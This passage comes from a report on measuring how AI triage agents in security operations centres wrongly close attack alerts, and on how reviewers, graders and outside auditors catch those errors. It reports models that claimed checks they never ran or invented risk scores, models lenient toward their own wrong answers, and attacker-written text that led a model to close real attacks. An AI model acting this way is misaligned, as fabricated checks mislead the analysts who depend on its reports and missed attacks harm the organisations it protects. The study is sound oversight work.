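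The recordings supplied with harmless alerts may also have made the task easier, because Jajodia and colleagues had separated out the attack traffic. A model could therefore often reach the right verdict by checking the recording for anything malicious, without working out whether the alert was justified.

However, trouble finding evidence cannot explain all the missed attacks. In ALERT-BENCH, agents missed 602 attack alerts, and in 391 of those cases at least one search had returned records. The agents may have found the wrong records or misjudged the right ones, and the published counts do not separate the two.

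Half the alerts in SIABench's larger set came from attacks, compared with 18% in ALERT-BENCH. This difference has no direct effect on the miss rate, but it could have an indirect one, because an agent that searches a SIEM full of harmless activity may become more likely to expect a harmless explanation. Neither team tested this by changing the share of attacks while keeping the attack alerts the same.

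An agent's instructions probably matter a great deal. Tsegai and colleagues also ran the investigating component of their own agent, AIDA, alone on 300 of the alerts, again with GPT-4.1. It missed 4 of 54 attack alerts, or 7%, and escalated 5 harmless ones. Its instructions describe closing as the riskier decision and tell it to try other searches when the first ones find little. The software around it also distinguishes failed searches from those that return nothing, so the instructions may not fully explain the result.

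The instructions also include a warning that, for a scan, the alert's own text may be the only sign of an attack. The advice is sensible, but it suits a test in which nearly all the attack alerts come from scans. The team had developed the prompts on other alerts from the same recording, so the 7% may be too optimistic for other attacks.

The two triage tests had no model in common, so the effect of the model is the hardest to judge. When Tsegai and colleagues ran all of AIDA with five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the miss rate on the 300 alerts ranged from zero to 91%. Gemma4 31B missed nothing, but more than a third of its escalations were unnecessary. Qwen3.5 9B missed 7%, the same as GPT-4.1, and did much better than two models many times its size. The choice of model can therefore change the result greatly, but these runs don't show how GPT-5 would have done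 with the five simpler designs.

Two experiments would help separate the explanations. One would give GPT-4.1 the relevant records for every ALERT-BENCH alert and measure how much its miss rate fell. The other would run GPT-5 on the same alerts with only the search tools.

### Alerts from working SOCs

Wei and colleagues tested CORTEX on cases from real companies and treated the analysts' final decisions as the right answers. CORTEX's agents ran on GPT-5 mini. They compared CORTEX with a single agent that had the same tools and one that had no tools.

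The published results do not include a miss rate, but they do include F1 scores. F1 is a measure that counts both kinds of error:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

CORTEX scored 0.78 on the alerts that analysts had escalated and 0.86 on those they had closed, where the formula uses true negatives in place of true positives. Its false-positive rate, which normally means the share of harmless alerts that a system escalates, was 14.2%. These figures are enough to calculate the miss rate.

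1. For every 100 wrong decisions (FP + FN = 100), an F1 of 0.78 implies about 177 correct escalations.
2. An F1 of 0.86 implies about 307 correct closures.
3. If 14.2% of harmless alerts were escalated, there were about 51 needless escalations, because 51 / (51 + 307) = 14.2%.
4. The other 49 errors were wrong closures, so the miss rate was 49 / (177 + 49), or about 22%.

The same calculation gives miss rates of about 31% for the single agent with tools and 35% for the one without. Wei and colleagues describe the false-positive rate ambiguously, so the calculation needs checking. All three systems were tested on the same cases, so a correct calculation should give the same share of alerts that needed escalating for each system, and it does, at about 39%.

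A miss here means that CORTEX closed an alert that an analyst had escalated, and not every escalated alert is an attack. CORTEX's own rules, for instance, call for escalation whenever somebody gives administrator powers to a new account, even if the change was authorised. The 22% therefore measures disagreement with SOC practice. Wei and colleagues do not give the number of test cases, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error for this figure.

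CORTEX processed nearly six times as much text as the single agent with tools and took about two and a half minutes per alert instead of 45 seconds. It also got better results, unlike the ALERT-BENCH designs that used more computation. This may be because CORTEX made more than twice as many searches as the single agent, while the ALERT-BENCH designs spent much of their effort rechecking decisions. But CORTEX also had detailed criteria for each kind of case, and Wei and colleagues did not test how much those criteria improved the results.

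### Checks that never happened

An agent may also report a check that it never made. Elastic designed a benchmark largely to catch this, and uses it to compare language models inside its own agent. The test comes from a seller, but Elastic has less reason to favour one model over another than to favour its own product over a competitor's.

Elastic plants evidence of one intrusion in a working system and gives each model the same 21 requests, three of them about judging alerts. The supposed malware has the digital fingerprint of EICAR, a harmless test file that antivirus products flag by design. An agent that looks up the fingerprint on VirusTotal, which collects verdicts from many antivirus products, should always find it labelled "malicious". Elastic records every search and its result, then removes the models' names before a human or a language model scores the work from 1 to 10. An answer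 without the necessary check can score at most 6, even if correct.

Elastic reports that some models declared a file malicious or harmless without looking it up, and others invented a risk score for a user or machine instead of fetching the real one. An analyst who reads only the written reason cannot tell such a claim from a real finding. A cap of 6 seems generous for an agent that closes alerts unattended, because an invented check could be the only basis for closing an alert.

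The benchmark cannot produce a miss rate for closures because the planted intrusion counts as real in the test, so a model that called every alert an attack would never be wrong. Elastic also found that the ranking of models changed by task type, so a SOC choosing a model for triage should look at the scores for judging alerts. However, three requests per model is a very small sample.

The replay method is more useful than the scores. A tester can compare the checks an agent claims in its reason for closing an alert with the logged searches. The tester can then report how many closures relied on a check the agent never made, including closures that turned out to be correct.

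### How far the results carry

ALERT-BENCH is the only one of these tests that measures both searching and closing against a record of what the attacker did, but its attack alerts lack variety. The two rules for web-server 400 errors raised 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless alerts in the sample.

A fixed instruction to escalate everything from those two rules and close the rest would therefore have missed only five attack alerts, or 2.2%, with no needless escalations. It would have beaten all five designs without using a language model. Nobody could have known this without the labels, and in a real SOC the same instruction might fill the queue with broken links and routine internet scans. But the result shows that the test rarely includes what makes triage difficult, a single rule that fires on both attacks and ordinary work. The agents' readiness to close 400 errors might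 also be less of a mistake on a public website, where most such errors probably come from harmless causes or failed attacks.

The miss rates count individual alerts, but every design would have alerted an analyst to this intruder at some point. Even Chain-of-Verification escalated 67 attack alerts. An intruder who set off only one or two alerts might have gone unnoticed. The sample can't show how often that would happen, because it contains just two alerts from the attacker gaining administrator rights and none from the theft of data.

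A buyer should therefore not take 40% as an estimate for any product, especially since none of the five designs is commercial. The finding about empty searches is more likely to apply to other agents, because any agent that searches a SIEM will sometimes find nothing and have to decide what that means. But this finding comes from one model and one recording, so a buyer should check for the fault rather than assume an agent has it.

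Another limitation is that the models tested, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all date from 2025. There appears to be no published replay of closing decisions with the leading commercial models of 2026. *SecRespond* (2026) tests newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but on responding to a break-in that has already happened. *SIR-Bench* (2026) is closer to triage. Its 794 cases, based on 129 patterns from past incidents, test whether an agent reaches the right verdict and whether it discovers anything beyond what the alert contained. The agent in that study correctly rejected 73.4% of false alarms, within the 70% to 80% range that the paper gives for human analysts. At that rate, it would send about 2,650 of 9,980 harmless alerts to analysts, while Direct-Prompt, at its ALERT-BENCH rate, would send about 10. The *SIR-Bench* agent may well miss fewer attacks because it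 escalates so many more alerts, but its rate of rejecting false alarms doesn't measure missed attacks.

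## Getting a second opinion on a closed alert

A replay measures how an agent handled past alerts. To catch its mistakes on current ones, a SOC can get a second opinion, a fresh judgement on an alert the agent has already decided. The reviewer may be the same agent, another language model, another firm's agent or a human analyst. Even a reviewer with a low miss rate may be of little use if it misses the same attacks as the first agent, so the SOC needs to know what each reviewer sees and which errors it is likely to repeat.

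| Reviewer | What it usually sees | Errors it is likely to share with the first agent |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent | Its own searches, results and reasoning | Almost any, because the model and the evidence are the same |
| Another model | The alert and the first agent's case file | Anything the first agent failed to look for, and mistakes common to many models |
| Another firm's agent | The alert and the results of its own searches | Gaps in the SOC's telemetry, and the model's mistakes if both products run on the same one |
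| A human analyst | The case file, further searches, and what colleagues know | Gaps in the telemetry, and the agent's conclusion if the analyst reads it first |

### Asking the same agent again

Two of the five designs in ALERT-BENCH, Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification, reviewed their own decisions with their earlier searches and reasoning still available to them. Tsegai and colleagues compared the verdicts before and after this review. Some of the counts below are calculated from their published scores.

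| | Self-Refine | Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts that the review corrected | 16 | 25 |
| Correct verdicts that the review made wrong | 79 | 132 |
| Attack alerts closed, before and after | 109, then 115 | 104, then 158 |
| Harmless alerts escalated, before and after | 8, then 65 | 16, then 69 |

Both designs would have done better without the review. Self-Refine mostly turned closures into escalations, and at least 57 of the 73 alerts it reopened were harmless. Chain-of-Verification closed 79 alerts that had been escalated, and at least 54 of them were attack alerts. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model reread the same evidence and retrieved no new records.

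A SOC can limit the damage by letting a reviewer reopen closed alerts but never close escalated ones. Under that rule, Self-Refine's review could not have added any missed attack alerts. But it would have sent 73 closed alerts to analysts, at most 16 of them from the attack, and left at least 93 attack alerts closed.

In a simulation without such a rule, reported in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026), a language model decided which alerts from earlier detection stages should reach analysts. It removed 90% of the false positives it saw and 31% to 44% of the attacks.

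Starting a fresh session, so that the model no longer sees its earlier reasoning, may not help much either. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written, then had the same model look for them. Its F1 score was 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that chance could explain. This is weak evidence, because Song could not check the records of these same-model reviews against the model's raw output.

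Models may also be more likely to accept their own mistakes. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than wrong answers from other models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer an average of 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also found signs that models favour other models from the same family.

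The bias varies a lot, and *UDA* (2025) found that some models underrate their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that a model that ranks its own answers first may simply have written better ones. That objection does not apply to *Verification Mirage*, which compared only wrong answers. None of these experiments used security alerts, but an agent that reviews its own wrong closure is in much the same position as those models.

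### How AIDA separates the roles

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA to avoid the problems they had found in self-review. One model plays three roles, with access to only part of the record in each.

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests up to five searches. Ordinary software runs them and adds the results to a record that nobody can overwrite.
2. The Strategist commits to a proposed verdict and cites the evidence for it. If it has used all its searches, it must decide on what it has.
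3. The Adversary receives the alert, the proposed verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It can object that the evidence contradicts the verdict or that a particular piece of evidence is missing. It cannot run searches itself.
4. The Judge weighs the verdict and the objection against the evidence. To escalate, it needs concrete evidence of an attack. To close, it needs evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing. If something important is missing, it can order another round of searches, up to three rounds in all.

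In one case, the Strategist proposed escalating an alert about seven successful logins to a mail account within three minutes, with a confidence of 0.95. The Adversary objected that no logins had failed or come from outside the company, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge closed the alert, which was indeed harmless.

On the 1,247 ALERT-BENCH alerts, AIDA closed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, a miss rate of 3.1%, compared with 40% or more for the five simpler designs. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, mostly because attacks make up 18% of the sample. Only 12 of the 230 alerts it escalated were harmless. If AIDA escalated the same share of harmless alerts in a SOC that had 9,980 of them, it would produce about 117 needless escalations.

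However, the second opinion did not lower the miss rate. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times and was right every time, but in each case, as with the mail login, the Strategist had wanted to escalate a harmless alert. The Judge also approved all 986 closures that the Strategist proposed, including seven that were wrong. If the Strategist's proposals had been final, the miss rate would still have been 3.1%, but there would have been 43 needless escalations instead of 12.

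The low miss rate therefore came from the first investigation. AIDA made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, while the simpler designs made about as many before closing as before escalating. AIDA also never decided on an attack alert without first finding at least one record. Its instructions may suit this recording better than other recordings.

Seven wrong closures are too few to show that such a review cannot catch misses. Three of the seven were the alerts mentioned earlier whose log lines match harmless ones, so any reviewer would have had difficulty catching them.

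The instructions may also have discouraged objections to closures. The Adversary is told to set a high bar for closing, but also to treat incomplete evidence as a reason to weaken its objection, not to change its verdict. The Judge is told that an objection rated below 0.4 is close to agreement. In all 1,216 cases where the Judge upheld the Strategist, including the seven misses, the Adversary had rated its objection at 0.2 or lower. A SOC using a similar design could try instructions that treat missing evidence as grounds for a strong objection to closing, and use a replay to count the extra escalations.

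### Which part of the review helped

Tsegai and colleagues also removed the roles one at a time, using 300 of the alerts, 54 of which came from the attack. The counts below are calculated from their published scores.

| Roles | Who decides | Attack alerts closed | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | Strategist | 4 | 5 |
| Strategist and Adversary | Adversary | 3 | 9 |
| Strategist and Judge | Judge | 2 | 4 |
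| All three | Judge | 4 | 1 |

The clearest result supports having a separate judge, rather than the Adversary, make the final decision. When the Adversary made it, needless escalations rose from one to nine, and the F1 score fell from 0.952 to 0.895, a larger drop than chance would readily explain.

The evidence that the Adversary helps is much weaker. Without it, the F1 score was 0.946, almost the same as for the full system, and the agent processed less than half as much text. The agent also closed two fewer attack alerts, although a difference of two could easily be due to chance. The full system did not clearly outperform the Strategist working alone either.

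The value of extra rounds depended on the model. With GPT-4.1, the Judge never ordered a second round. With GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model, extra rounds corrected 7 wrong verdicts and made no correct ones wrong. With the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, they corrected 18 wrong verdicts but made 33 correct ones wrong.

A SOC can save money by reviewing only some verdicts, but it has to choose them carefully. *WARDEN*, Zane's master's thesis, describes a triage agent whose verdicts go to a challenger only if the alert is severe or the agent's confidence is low. Confident closures of low-severity alerts go unchallenged, yet an agent can be confident and wrong, as AIDA's Strategist was about the mail login. Zane tested the system on 60 real alerts and reports 90% satisfaction among analysts. That suggests the analysts found the output useful, but it doesn't measure how many alerts about real attacks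 the system closed.

### How often two reviewers miss the same attack

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share p of attack alerts. The correlation between their misses, written ρ, is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both reviewers miss exactly the same alerts. The share of attack alerts that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

The first term is the share that two independent reviewers would both miss. The second is the additional share that both reviewers miss because of shared weaknesses. The results below assume that each reviewer has a 10% miss rate.

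| Correlation (ρ) | Attack alerts that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 7.75% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, a second reviewer as good as the first catches fewer than half of its misses.

A SOC can estimate the correlation by running both reviewers on the same replay. If each misses 10 of 100 attack alerts, and 6 of those are missed by both, then 0.06 = 0.01 + ρ × 0.09, so ρ is about 0.56. If both missed only 4 of the same alerts, ρ would be about 0.33. Because a difference of two alerts changes ρ this much, the estimate needs many attack alerts, preferably from many different attacks.

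ALERT-BENCH shows the same effect with more than two reviewers. The miss rates of the five simpler designs multiply to about 4.1%, so if their misses had been independent, all five would have closed the same 9 or so of the 225 attack alerts. Tsegai and colleagues found that all five closed the same 26. All five also caught the same 32, compared with about 4 expected if their misses were independent.

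Some alerts were evidently harder than others for every design. The scan of the WordPress site accounted for 20 of the 26 shared misses but only 94 of the 225 attack alerts.

Even so, 199 of the 225 attack alerts were escalated by at least one design. A SOC could therefore run all five and escalate an alert whenever any of them did. That would reduce the miss rate to 11.6%, but it would also escalate 143 of the 1,022 harmless alerts, compared with one for Direct-Prompt alone. In a SOC with 9,980 harmless alerts, this would mean about 1,400 needless investigations, or 700 hours of work at 30 minutes each.

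All five designs used GPT-4.1, but AIDA, running on the same model, escalated 23 of the 26 shared misses. Most of these misses therefore came from the designs' investigation methods or instructions, and changing the model alone might not have fixed them.

### How much a different model adds

Studies outside security suggest that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

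Models from 2026 show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula above gives a similar ratio. Two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong in about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent.

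Using a second model from a different company made little difference to error correlation in that study. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between those from the same one, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one. That low correlation seems useful in a reviewer, but the small models chose the better response only 66% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A reviewer that weak would probably reopen a great many harmless alerts.

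*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an even higher average correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The correlation among human forecasters is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

Adding more models does not solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

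k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The models were older than those in the study by Hossain and colleagues, but asking them to reason step by step slightly increased the correlation.

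A majority vote can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it. If a SOC asks several models about a closed alert, it should therefore review the dissenting verdicts instead of just accepting the majority's. Analysts will have to spend some time on each dissent, and most will presumably be false alarms.

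A different model can still catch some errors that the original model would miss in two reviews. Song found that one fresh-session review by the original model and one by GPT-5.4, from another company, together caught 56.7% of the planted errors, while two fresh-session reviews by the original model caught 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer and not from the difference between the models. A lightweight model from a third company did no better than the original.

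These studies measure errors of every kind on tasks other than triage, so a SOC cannot use their correlations to predict how many attacks two agents would both close. But they give good reason not to assume that the agents' errors are uncorrelated. Until a SOC has measured the correlation, 0.5 is a more cautious assumption than zero.

Another firm's agent makes its own searches, which is an advantage over a second model that reads the first agent's file. Results from ALERT-BENCH suggest that separate searches could matter more than the choice of model. A second firm with its own contract also has no stake in the first firm's score. But its agent may run on the same model, and it searches the same telemetry, so neither agent can search a log that the SOC never collected. The SOC should ask both firms which model they use and compare the two agents' misses in a replay.

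### When the reviewer sees only the case file

Tsegai and colleagues also ran AIDA on 337 alerts from a second AIT recording, 20 of them from an attack. It missed one of the 20, the alert described earlier, where the agent's search returned only the alert itself. The Adversary and the Judge looked at the same single record and agreed to close the alert.

The Adversary could have asked for a search on the scanner's address, but only if it had noticed that the search was missing. A reviewer that can run its own searches has a better chance of finding the rest of the scan. Ideally, it should start from the alert alone and read the first agent's file only after reaching its own verdict.

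Some tools score only the written case. AirMDR's *New Open-Source SOC Grader* (2026) announced a free tool that uses a language model to assess how well an investigation's plan, evidence, context, reasoning and next steps are documented. AirMDR also sells AI-assisted investigations. According to its *Measuring What Matters*, this kind of scoring generates the questions an analyst should ask about the type of alert in question, checks whether the case answers them, and then scores how complete and rigorous the work was.

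AirMDR's *SOC Grader* works from alert details and case documentation that the user supplies, and its instructions do not mention searching the telemetry. It can therefore identify that a report omits the account's earlier logins, but not whether a statement such as "no unusual logins in the past week" is true. Some models in Elastic's benchmark reported checks that they had never run, and a grader that reads only the report would probably give them credit for those checks.

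A low score is still a good reason to reopen a case, especially if the agent closed it without citing evidence. But a high score doesn't show the closure was right, and a correct closure with a one-line explanation may score badly. SOC Grader also runs on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so it may use the same model as the agent whose work it scores. AirMDR itself recommends combining automatic scoring with manual review.

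Slips, an intrusion detection project, uses a similar method to compare AI-written analyses of incidents. It sensibly guards against favouritism by hiding which model wrote each analysis and shuffling the order. Some favouritism may remain, since the models in *Verification Mirage* were lenient towards their own errors even when they weren't told who had written the work.

Text written by an attacker can also mislead both the agent and a reviewer who reads the same records. Canale found that such text made a model close more alerts about real attacks.

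### What a human reviewer adds

A human analyst can ask employees and colleagues about things that are not in the telemetry. People also seem to make more varied mistakes than models do. Kohli estimates that ten people judging the same sentences were worth four to six independent votes, compared with about two for the nine models. However, the estimate for people compares them only with each other, so it does not measure how often a person and a model make the same mistake.

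In a SOC, the analyst and the agent could share many habits if the agent has learned them from the team's past closures. An analyst from another team or company is less likely to share those habits but will know less about the organisation.

The analyst should also record a verdict before seeing the agent's. AIDA's record of evidence and objections might help an analyst check a closure quickly, or it might lead them to accept an incorrect closure. Tsegai and colleagues leave this question to future work.

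Analysts cannot review every closure. The third agent in the earlier comparison closed 9,500 of 10,000 alerts, including two from attacks, and reviewing all the closures at 30 minutes each would take 4,750 hours. A second model could review them first and send analysts only the ones it disputes. Suppose this model misses 10% of attack alerts, its misses have a correlation of 0.5 with the first agent's, and it reopens 5% of the harmless closures. It would catch about one of the two missed attack alerts on average, and analysts would spend about 237 hours reviewing 475 harmless ones. If its misses were independent of the first agent's, it would usually catch both, and analysts would spend the same time on harmless alerts.

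## Commissioning an outside verifier

A SOC can run replays and gather second opinions itself, but its staff may not have the time, and the managers who bought the agent have a reason to hope for a good result. An outside verifier can help with both problems. But as of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an outside audit of alerts that an agent closed. The Cloud Security Alliance's experiment with Dropzone AI, which a Business Wire release calls the first large independent study of its kind, measured how well analysts worked with a tool.

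Sellers can show buyers other outside evidence, such as results from staged attacks or an accountant's report on their internal controls, but none of it shows how many alerts the agent closed wrongly. A SOC that wants that number has to commission a verifier and settle the terms before the work starts.

### What MITRE's evaluations measure

MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the nearest established outside test, a yearly evaluation of attack-detection products called ATT&CK Evaluations. A team of 12 to 15 people picks real attackers and imitates their methods with Caldera, MITRE's software for staging attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). In 2025, MITRE imitated the hacking group Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda, which SC Media describes as backed by the Chinese state. For each step of an attack,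 MITRE records whether the product detected it and how much the product reported. MITRE also counts false positives and, since 2024, has recorded how many alerts each product raises.

MITRE stages the attacks, so the right answers don't depend on any analyst's verdict. But IT-Administrator's *EDR und XDR* compares the test to an open-book exam, because MITRE names the attacker months ahead and sellers set up their products for that attacker. Sellers may also change settings during the test, although MITRE marks any detection that followed a change. Brook Chelmo, who works in marketing at the security company Exabeam, calls the resulting configuration "MITRE mode", which nobody would use in daily operation.

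MITRE publishes counts for each attack step. It gives no "scores, rankings, or ratings", according to MITRE Engenuity's *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations*. Sellers work out the percentages themselves. In 2023, only Palo Alto Networks claimed a perfect score, but CrowdStrike and Microsoft also reported 100% coverage. According to Techzine, they had counted steps that their products recorded as telemetry without raising an alert. This matters because a triage agent never receives a step that raises no alert. Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told buyers not to trust claims of 100%, SecurityWeek reported. She suspected such sellers of showing only the results that suited them or using unrealistic settings, among other things.

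No MITRE round appears to have tested autonomous closure. MITRE scores whether a product detected an attack step, so a product could earn full credit for a step even if its triage agent would later have closed the alert. MITRE's separate rounds for managed services, in which a provider monitors a customer's systems, come closer because a provider that wrongly closed an alert would presumably not report that step to the customer. But the result would look the same if the provider had never detected the step. To measure wrong closures, MITRE would have to record every decision to close an alert, but MITRE Engenuity's call for the third managed-services round lists only cloud attacks, response and containment, and post-incident analysis.

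MITRE has promised a single scoring framework and "no vendor-controlled results" for 2026. These changes should make the percentages easier to compare, but they don't extend the test to decisions to close alerts.

### When sellers can stay away

Participation in MITRE's main evaluation fell from 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025 (Poireault, 2026, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*). Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew from the 2025 round, saying they wanted to concentrate on product development. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, accepted that taking part requires a lot of staff time. He also told Infosecurity Magazine that MITRE may have made the test too hard that year, and that it had stopped holding the forum where it discussed each test's aims with vendors.

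Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, was less charitable. He called the evaluations "vendor theater", in which companies spend heavily on publicity instead of better security, though CrowdStrike itself took part in 2025. Palo Alto Networks (2025) said it had detected every attack technique in the previous two rounds. Poor results therefore don't obviously explain its departure, although a company with a perfect record has little to gain from a harder test.

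MITRE's invitation to sellers doesn't mention a fee, so a buyer who wants to know who pays for the test will have to ask. In any case, entry is voluntary and sellers pay for their own staff. MITRE therefore needs their cooperation, which puts some pressure on it to design a test they will accept.

Palo Alto Networks has since joined PIVOT, along with CrowdStrike, Broadcom, Fortinet and Sophos. PIVOT is a new test by the British company SE Labs, which follows each attack from start to finish and distinguishes between products that stop it and products that notice it but let the attacker continue. Results are due in January 2027, and analysts from Gartner and Forrester will be able to examine the evidence first. This is a useful safeguard, but reviewing SE Labs' records is not the same as repeating the test. PIVOT could reveal some consequences of wrongly closing an alert, but Poireault describes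 no separate score for decisions to close alerts.

AV-Comparatives (2026), an Austrian testing company, includes harmless administrative work in one of its tests to measure how many needless alerts each product raises. It certified nine products in that test and doesn't name any that failed. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reports that 11 of 14 products passed a later test, but doesn't name the other three. A buyer who can't find a product on either list can't tell whether it failed or never entered.

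### Audits of controls

Many sellers can also produce a SOC 2 report. SOC here stands for System and Organization Controls, not security operations centre. For this report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls, such as its procedures for keeping customers' data secure. A Type 1 report covers how the controls were designed at one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked as described over a period, often several months.

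Suppose a seller's controls include having a senior analyst review 50 closed alerts each week. The auditor can ask for several weeks' records and confirm that the reviews took place. The seller may still pass if the analyst spent ten seconds on each alert and approved them all, because the auditor is checking that the seller follows its procedure. To learn how many alerts the agent wrongly closed, the auditor would have to investigate them from scratch.

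A SOC 2 report still has some value to a verifier. For example, evidence that the seller restricts who can alter its logs makes the agent's recorded verdicts more trustworthy. A SOC can also ask for the verifier's own SOC 2 report before handing over any telemetry.

A SOC also shouldn't assume that the 2026 laws on AI auditors in California and Illinois cover its agent. A lawyer needs to check their scope, because AI laws often apply only to certain systems, such as the largest models or software that makes decisions about people's jobs. An agent that closes security alerts could fall outside both categories, even if it runs on one of the largest models. If a law did apply, the lawyer should check whether the required audit would examine the agent's verdicts or only procedures. Until that is clear, the SOC should put everything it needs into its own contract.

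### Who chooses and pays the verifier

The first term to settle is who hires the verifier. Security offers little direct evidence on this, but *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a similar arrangement in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain factories there must submit a pollution audit every year. Each factory picks and pays its own audit firm, which takes readings on three visits and reports them to the factory and the regulator.

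The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 factories. They randomly chose 240 to continue as before and 233 to follow new rules.

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900). Factories under the old rules reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was usually too little to cover the cost of taking the readings.
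3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits known as back-checks, typically about ten days later.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

The researchers also arranged back-checks at some of the factories under the old rules. In these checks, 56% of readings were within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported about 85%, a gap of 29 percentage points. Under the new rules, the gap was about 5 points. The figures for soot and other airborne particles were especially suspicious. Under the old rules, auditors reported 73% of these readings in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with only 19% in the back-checks.

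Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when the new rules applied. The result is therefore not explained by the new scheme attracting better firms. Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones.

The experiment cannot show that payment alone made the difference, because the researchers changed several things at once. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but this comparison was not randomised. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor whom nobody checks could simply keep a higher fee, and an auditor who needs the factory's business next year gains from being lenient even with some checks.

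The old rules already had safeguards: auditors needed certification, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. A verifier's contractual promise of impartiality is therefore weak protection if the seller picks the verifier and may hire it again.

Checking closed alerts differs from auditing factory pollution. Instruments measure pollution, but two honest experts may disagree about an alert. Gujarat's regulator can have a factory's electricity cut off, while a SOC can mainly threaten to take its business elsewhere. The SOC is also the seller's customer, so it usually wants to know what the agent missed. But a manager who argued for buying the agent may not, and a company that runs the agent for its own customers is in much the same position as the factory.

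It is sensible to copy all of these measures together. Somebody with no stake in the purchase, such as the organisation's internal audit department, should choose the verifier and pay it a fixed fee whatever the result. Several customers of the same seller could also pay into a common fund. The fee has to cover the work. The two-expert review described earlier takes 200 hours for 200 alerts, or 30 minutes per judgement, so a verifier that offers to do it in 40 hours is planning on six minutes per judgement. A second firm should then judge a random 20% of the same alerts without seeing the verifier's answers, which adds 20 hours if it uses one expert. The verifier should know that these checks will happen but not which alerts they will cover.

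### Access to the raw telemetry

The verifier needs to be able to search the SIEM, not just read the case files the agent wrote. A case file that lacks the crucial record can mislead even a fully independent verifier, as one misled AIDA's Adversary and Judge.

The verifier's access should include logs that the agent cannot search. Suppose the SOC stores DNS records but has never connected them to the agent. A verifier that finds stolen documents leaving through DNS can report both that the agent closed an alert about a real attack and that the agent lacked the evidence to recognize it. The SOC can then connect the DNS records before deciding whether the model is at fault.

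The verifier should also draw its own sample from a complete list of alerts. To check that the list is complete, it can compare the SIEM's count with the agent's. If the SIEM raised 30,000 alerts in a month and the agent's records contain 28,900 decisions, somebody has to account for the other 1,100. Fixed rules may have closed them, or the agent may have crashed.

Even with full access, an outsider lacks local knowledge. A verifier at the Illinois centre might have labelled alerts from the undocumented scanner as attacks and counted the agent's correct closures as misses. The contract should therefore name somebody in the SOC who can answer questions about people and machines. That person should not know the agent's verdict on the alert, because their answer may hint at it. The verifier should record each question and answer, since even a confident answer can be wrong.

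### The right to test and publish

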